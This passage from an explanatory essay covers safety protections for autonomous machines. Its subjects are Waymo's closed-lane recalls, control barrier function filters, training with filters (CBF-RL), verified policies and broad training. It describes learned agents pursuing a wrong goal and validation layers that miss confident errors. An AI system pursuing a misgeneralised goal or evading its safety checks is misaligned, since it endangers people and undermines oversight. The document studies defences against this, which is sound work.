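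More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Just before the last three, Waymo had released another fix, a software update on 6 November intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

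California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo filed the second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

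The public record does not show how uncertain the cars' software was. The June report attributes the problem to giving other hazards too much priority, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, and the field for the cause is blank. The software may have confidently treated a closed lane as open, registered some doubt and kept going, or recognised the closure but ranked another danger above it. The case therefore shows that the cars failed to avoid closed lanes, but not what went wrong inside the software. These accounts also don't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

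NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of Waymo cars that, on faster roads, could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. A better detector would not have fixed this, because the cars responded too weakly to flooding they had already detected.

Correcting a known error can also take more than one attempt. In November, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of these violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

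### Why some protection should ignore the agent's confidence

If training did not require the network to detect the coin, an uncertainty estimate learned from the same data is unlikely to reflect the coin either. A fixed limit on speed, force or distance does not have this weakness.

Suppose the warehouse cart's policy would make 100 dangerous errors in a year, 40 of them with low measured uncertainty. An uncertainty alarm that catches 90% of the other 60 prevents 54 errors and leaves 46. Even a perfect uncertainty alarm would leave 40. A separate limit that blocks 95% of errors, whether or not the agent is uncertain, leaves 5 when used alone. Using both leaves about 2, provided that the limit works equally well on the errors the alarm misses.

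The 95% figure is an assumption, and it would be far too high for some hazards. But engineers can measure the actual figure by sabotaging the policy and driving the cart at test obstacles. They cannot test an uncertainty estimate this way for mistakes they have not thought of, because the estimate depends on what the network happened to learn.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes and changes or blocks it if it breaks a limit. One common design uses a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a cart approaching a shelf, a simple version is

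*h* = distance to the shelf − speed² / (2 × braking).

*h* is the distance that would remain between the cart and the shelf after an emergency stop. A cart moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that cut its speed by 2 metres per second every second, needs 1 metre to stop. If the shelf is 3 metres away, *h* is 2 metres.

A filter that waited for *h* to reach zero would have to brake as hard as possible at the last moment. The barrier method instead limits how quickly *h* can fall. For a controller that acts in steps, the condition is

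*h* after the next step ≥ ρ × *h* now,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.9, the cart may use up no more than a tenth of its remaining margin in one step.

At 3 metres, keeping the same speed for a tenth of a second reduces *h* from 2 to 1.8, which just meets the condition. At 2 metres, the same action would reduce *h* from 1 to 0.8, below the limit of 0.9. The filter then changes the proposed action only as much as needed to meet the condition, a step that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a projection. Here it slows the cart to about 1.9 metres per second, using roughly half of the available braking. As long as every step meets the condition, *h* stays above zero. The example leaves out the delay before the brakes respond, which a real filter would have to include.

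The calculation does not use the agent's goal, reward or uncertainty, so a policy that has confidently learned to drive at shelves would get the same treatment as one that made a single mistake.

### Training a policy with a filter

A permanent filter needs an accurate estimate of the machine's position, and it may require a calculation at every step that a small onboard computer can't easily finish in time. The policy may also never learn to behave safely by itself. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tests using the filter only during training. The filter corrects the action the policy proposes, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version. The policy also loses reward for each correction, and it loses more for larger ones, up to a limit.

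They first tested this on a simulated agent that had to cross a room full of obstacles. These are the success rates in 1,000 random rooms:

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The policy that trained with a filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than a policy that never had one. It had probably learned to rely on the filter's corrections. If engineers train a policy this way, a filter that fails in service is more dangerous than no filter, so they should test the policy with the filter switched off.

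Even for the best policy that Yang and colleagues trained, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. They present operation without a filter as an advantage of their method, but where a failure can injure someone, their results better support training with both the filter and the penalty and then keeping the filter.

The method was also tested without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have sent it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps. With a policy trained without the filter and penalty, it caught its feet on these stairs and stumbled. These tests show that the behaviour can carry over from simulation to a real machine, but the paper does not give the number of attempts, so the tests cannot establish how often the robot would fail.

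### Proving limits before release

Engineers can sometimes prove, before a machine runs, that its policy will stay within safe limits under stated conditions. The usual condition is a bound on sensor error. Suppose a cart steers by the rule

steering = 4 × distance from the centre of the aisle + 2 × heading error,

and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05. The steering command can then be wrong by up to 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3. With weights of 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, the largest error is 0.15. A proof has to track every position the cart could reach over many steps, and less variation in the commands usually makes that set of positions easier to keep small.

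Calculating the exact set of a neural network's possible outputs usually takes too much computation, so verification software calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set stays clear of the shelves, the cart will too, as long as the conditions hold. If the larger set touches a shelf, the result is inconclusive, because the exact set might not touch it.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train policies so that these proofs are more likely to succeed. At each training step, they pass the whole range of possible readings through the network, while other methods try individual errors one at a time. They also add a penalty for a wide range of outputs to the usual training objective. Their policies passed verification with input errors up to nine times as large as those that standard reinforcement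 learning policies could tolerate.

The designer has to choose the size of the penalty carefully, because a policy that always outputs the same command has no variation but is useless.

A proof of this kind covers confident errors as well as hesitant ones, since it includes every action the policy could take under the stated conditions. But those conditions allow only for small errors in the readings and assume known equations for how the machine moves. A row of cones that changes the meaning of a lane is not a small error in a reading, so a proof about staying in the lane would be valid but irrelevant.

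### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars have an onboard validation layer that does a similar job in a much larger system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the layer checks each of the car's proposed paths against traffic laws and hard limits based on physics, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said, and a car cannot start again after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because some of its rivals rely on a single model from sensors to steering. The reasoning is still sound, since a single model has no independent check on its own confident errors.

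Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, so the layer's learned parts could miss the same things the driving model misses. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes despite having this layer. A rule against driving in a closed lane works only if the system has identified the lane as closed. The published accounts do not explain what the validation layer did in those incidents.

### What a filter needs to know

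A filter's guarantee depends on its model of the machine. Suppose a wet floor halves the cart's maximum braking to 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second and 2 metres from the shelf, the true margin is 2 − 2²/(2 × 1) = 0, so the cart must brake as hard as it can immediately. The filter still uses the dry-floor figure and calculates a margin of 1 metre, so it brakes gently and the cart hits the shelf, even though the filter has worked as designed.

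Engineers could assume wet-floor braking all the time, but the cart would then need a 2-metre stopping distance at full speed, which would slow it down in every aisle. They could instead have the filter switch to the wet-floor distance only when the cart's recent movements differ from what its dynamics model predicted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions similar filters that use ensembles to represent uncertainty about learned dynamics. Switching makes the filter less restrictive on a dry floor, but the filter again relies partly on an estimate that can miss a change.

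A filter also depends on its sensors. If the cart's laser passes through a glass door 2 metres away and returns a distance of 10 metres, the filter calculates a margin of 9 metres because the door is missing from its data. A second type of sensor, such as sonar, would protect against this, but a second filter using the same laser would receive the same wrong distance.

The filter also covers only the hazards that someone has written into it. The formula for *h* includes the distance to a shelf but nothing about fire exits, so the filter will allow the cart to block one. Even if the list of hazards is complete, the limits can conflict. If a person steps out in front of the cart while another vehicle follows close behind, braking may violate one limit and continuing may violate another, so the designer has to decide in advance which takes priority. Waymo's June report, which refers to wrongly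 prioritised hazards, suggests how hard that decision can be on a freeway.

### The case for broader training

Training on a wide range of conditions makes an uncertainty estimate less necessary, because the agent meets fewer unfamiliar situations. It can also remove the error of a wrong goal instead of limiting the damage. For example, if the coin appears in many places during training, an agent that always runs right no longer earns the full reward.

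The variation has to be frequent enough to affect what the agent learns. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs right, and misses the coin in those levels, still averages 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points out of 10. Learning to find the coin would raise that average by only 0.1 points, so training may take a long time to correct the mistake. Designers can speed this up by showing the agent the rare cases more often than they occur in reality.

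Recent work with real robots supports broad training. Yang and colleagues trained their humanoid's policy in 4,096 parallel simulated environments with randomly varied physics, then used it on the real robot without further training. Outdoors, the robot climbed concrete stairs of different roughness, height and depth without a camera view of the steps, adjusting its feet by sensing the position and movement of its own body. It had no explicit uncertainty estimate. In their simulated room, random disturbances to the agent's movement reduced the best policy's success rate only from 92.7% to 91.7% with the filter off.

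The outdoor stairs had steps of 14 and 15 centimetres, so the test covered a fairly narrow range of step sizes. The filter, the penalty and the varied physics all contributed to the robot's success, and the hardware tests did not separate their effects. The tests are good evidence that a robot can cope with moderate changes it was not specifically prepared for, but they do not show what it would do on ice or on a staircase with a missing step.

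Waymo's record suggests a similar limit at a much larger scale. The company has long experience of driverless service and uses a separate AI critic to look for bad driving, both on the road and in what it reports as tens of billions of simulated miles. Its cars still entered closed lanes. The number of such closures in the training is missing from the published accounts, so these errors don't prove that broad training failed. But even this much experience evidently doesn't make other safeguards unnecessary.

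Engineers can look for wrong goals before release by separating things that always occurred together in training. Suppose the cart's delivery bay was always at the end of an aisle, with yellow markings and a worker standing nearby. The engineers could test the cart with the bay moved, the markings removed and the worker absent, in every combination. Three features give 2³ = 8 combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so they would have to start with the combinations that could cause the most harm. They would also have to notice the features before they could test them.

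The protections fail for different reasons, so a high-risk machine usually needs more than one of them:

| Type of error | Alarm based on uncertainty | Safety filter or validation layer | Verified policy | Broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Often misses it or reacts too late | Blocks actions that break a listed limit, but does not correct the goal | Covers only the limits in the proof | Can prevent it, if training separates the real goal from the false one |
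| Hazard missing from the reward | Usually misses it | Catches it if someone has written the limit down | Catches it if the proof includes the hazard | Little help unless designers also correct the reward |
| Familiar-looking scene with a different meaning | Often misses it | Catches it only if the system recognises what has changed | Usually outside the proof | Helps if training includes similar scenes |
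| Changed physics in a familiar-looking scene | Disagreement may miss it; prediction error can catch it afterwards | Works only if its safety margin covers the change | Works only within the stated range | Helps within the range of physics in training |
| Small sensor error | May catch it | Works if the safety margin allows for the error | Covers it up to the proven limit | Helps if training includes similar errors |
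| Visibly unfamiliar state | Its best use | Enforces the listed limits if its sensors and model still work | Usually outside the proof | Makes such states rarer |
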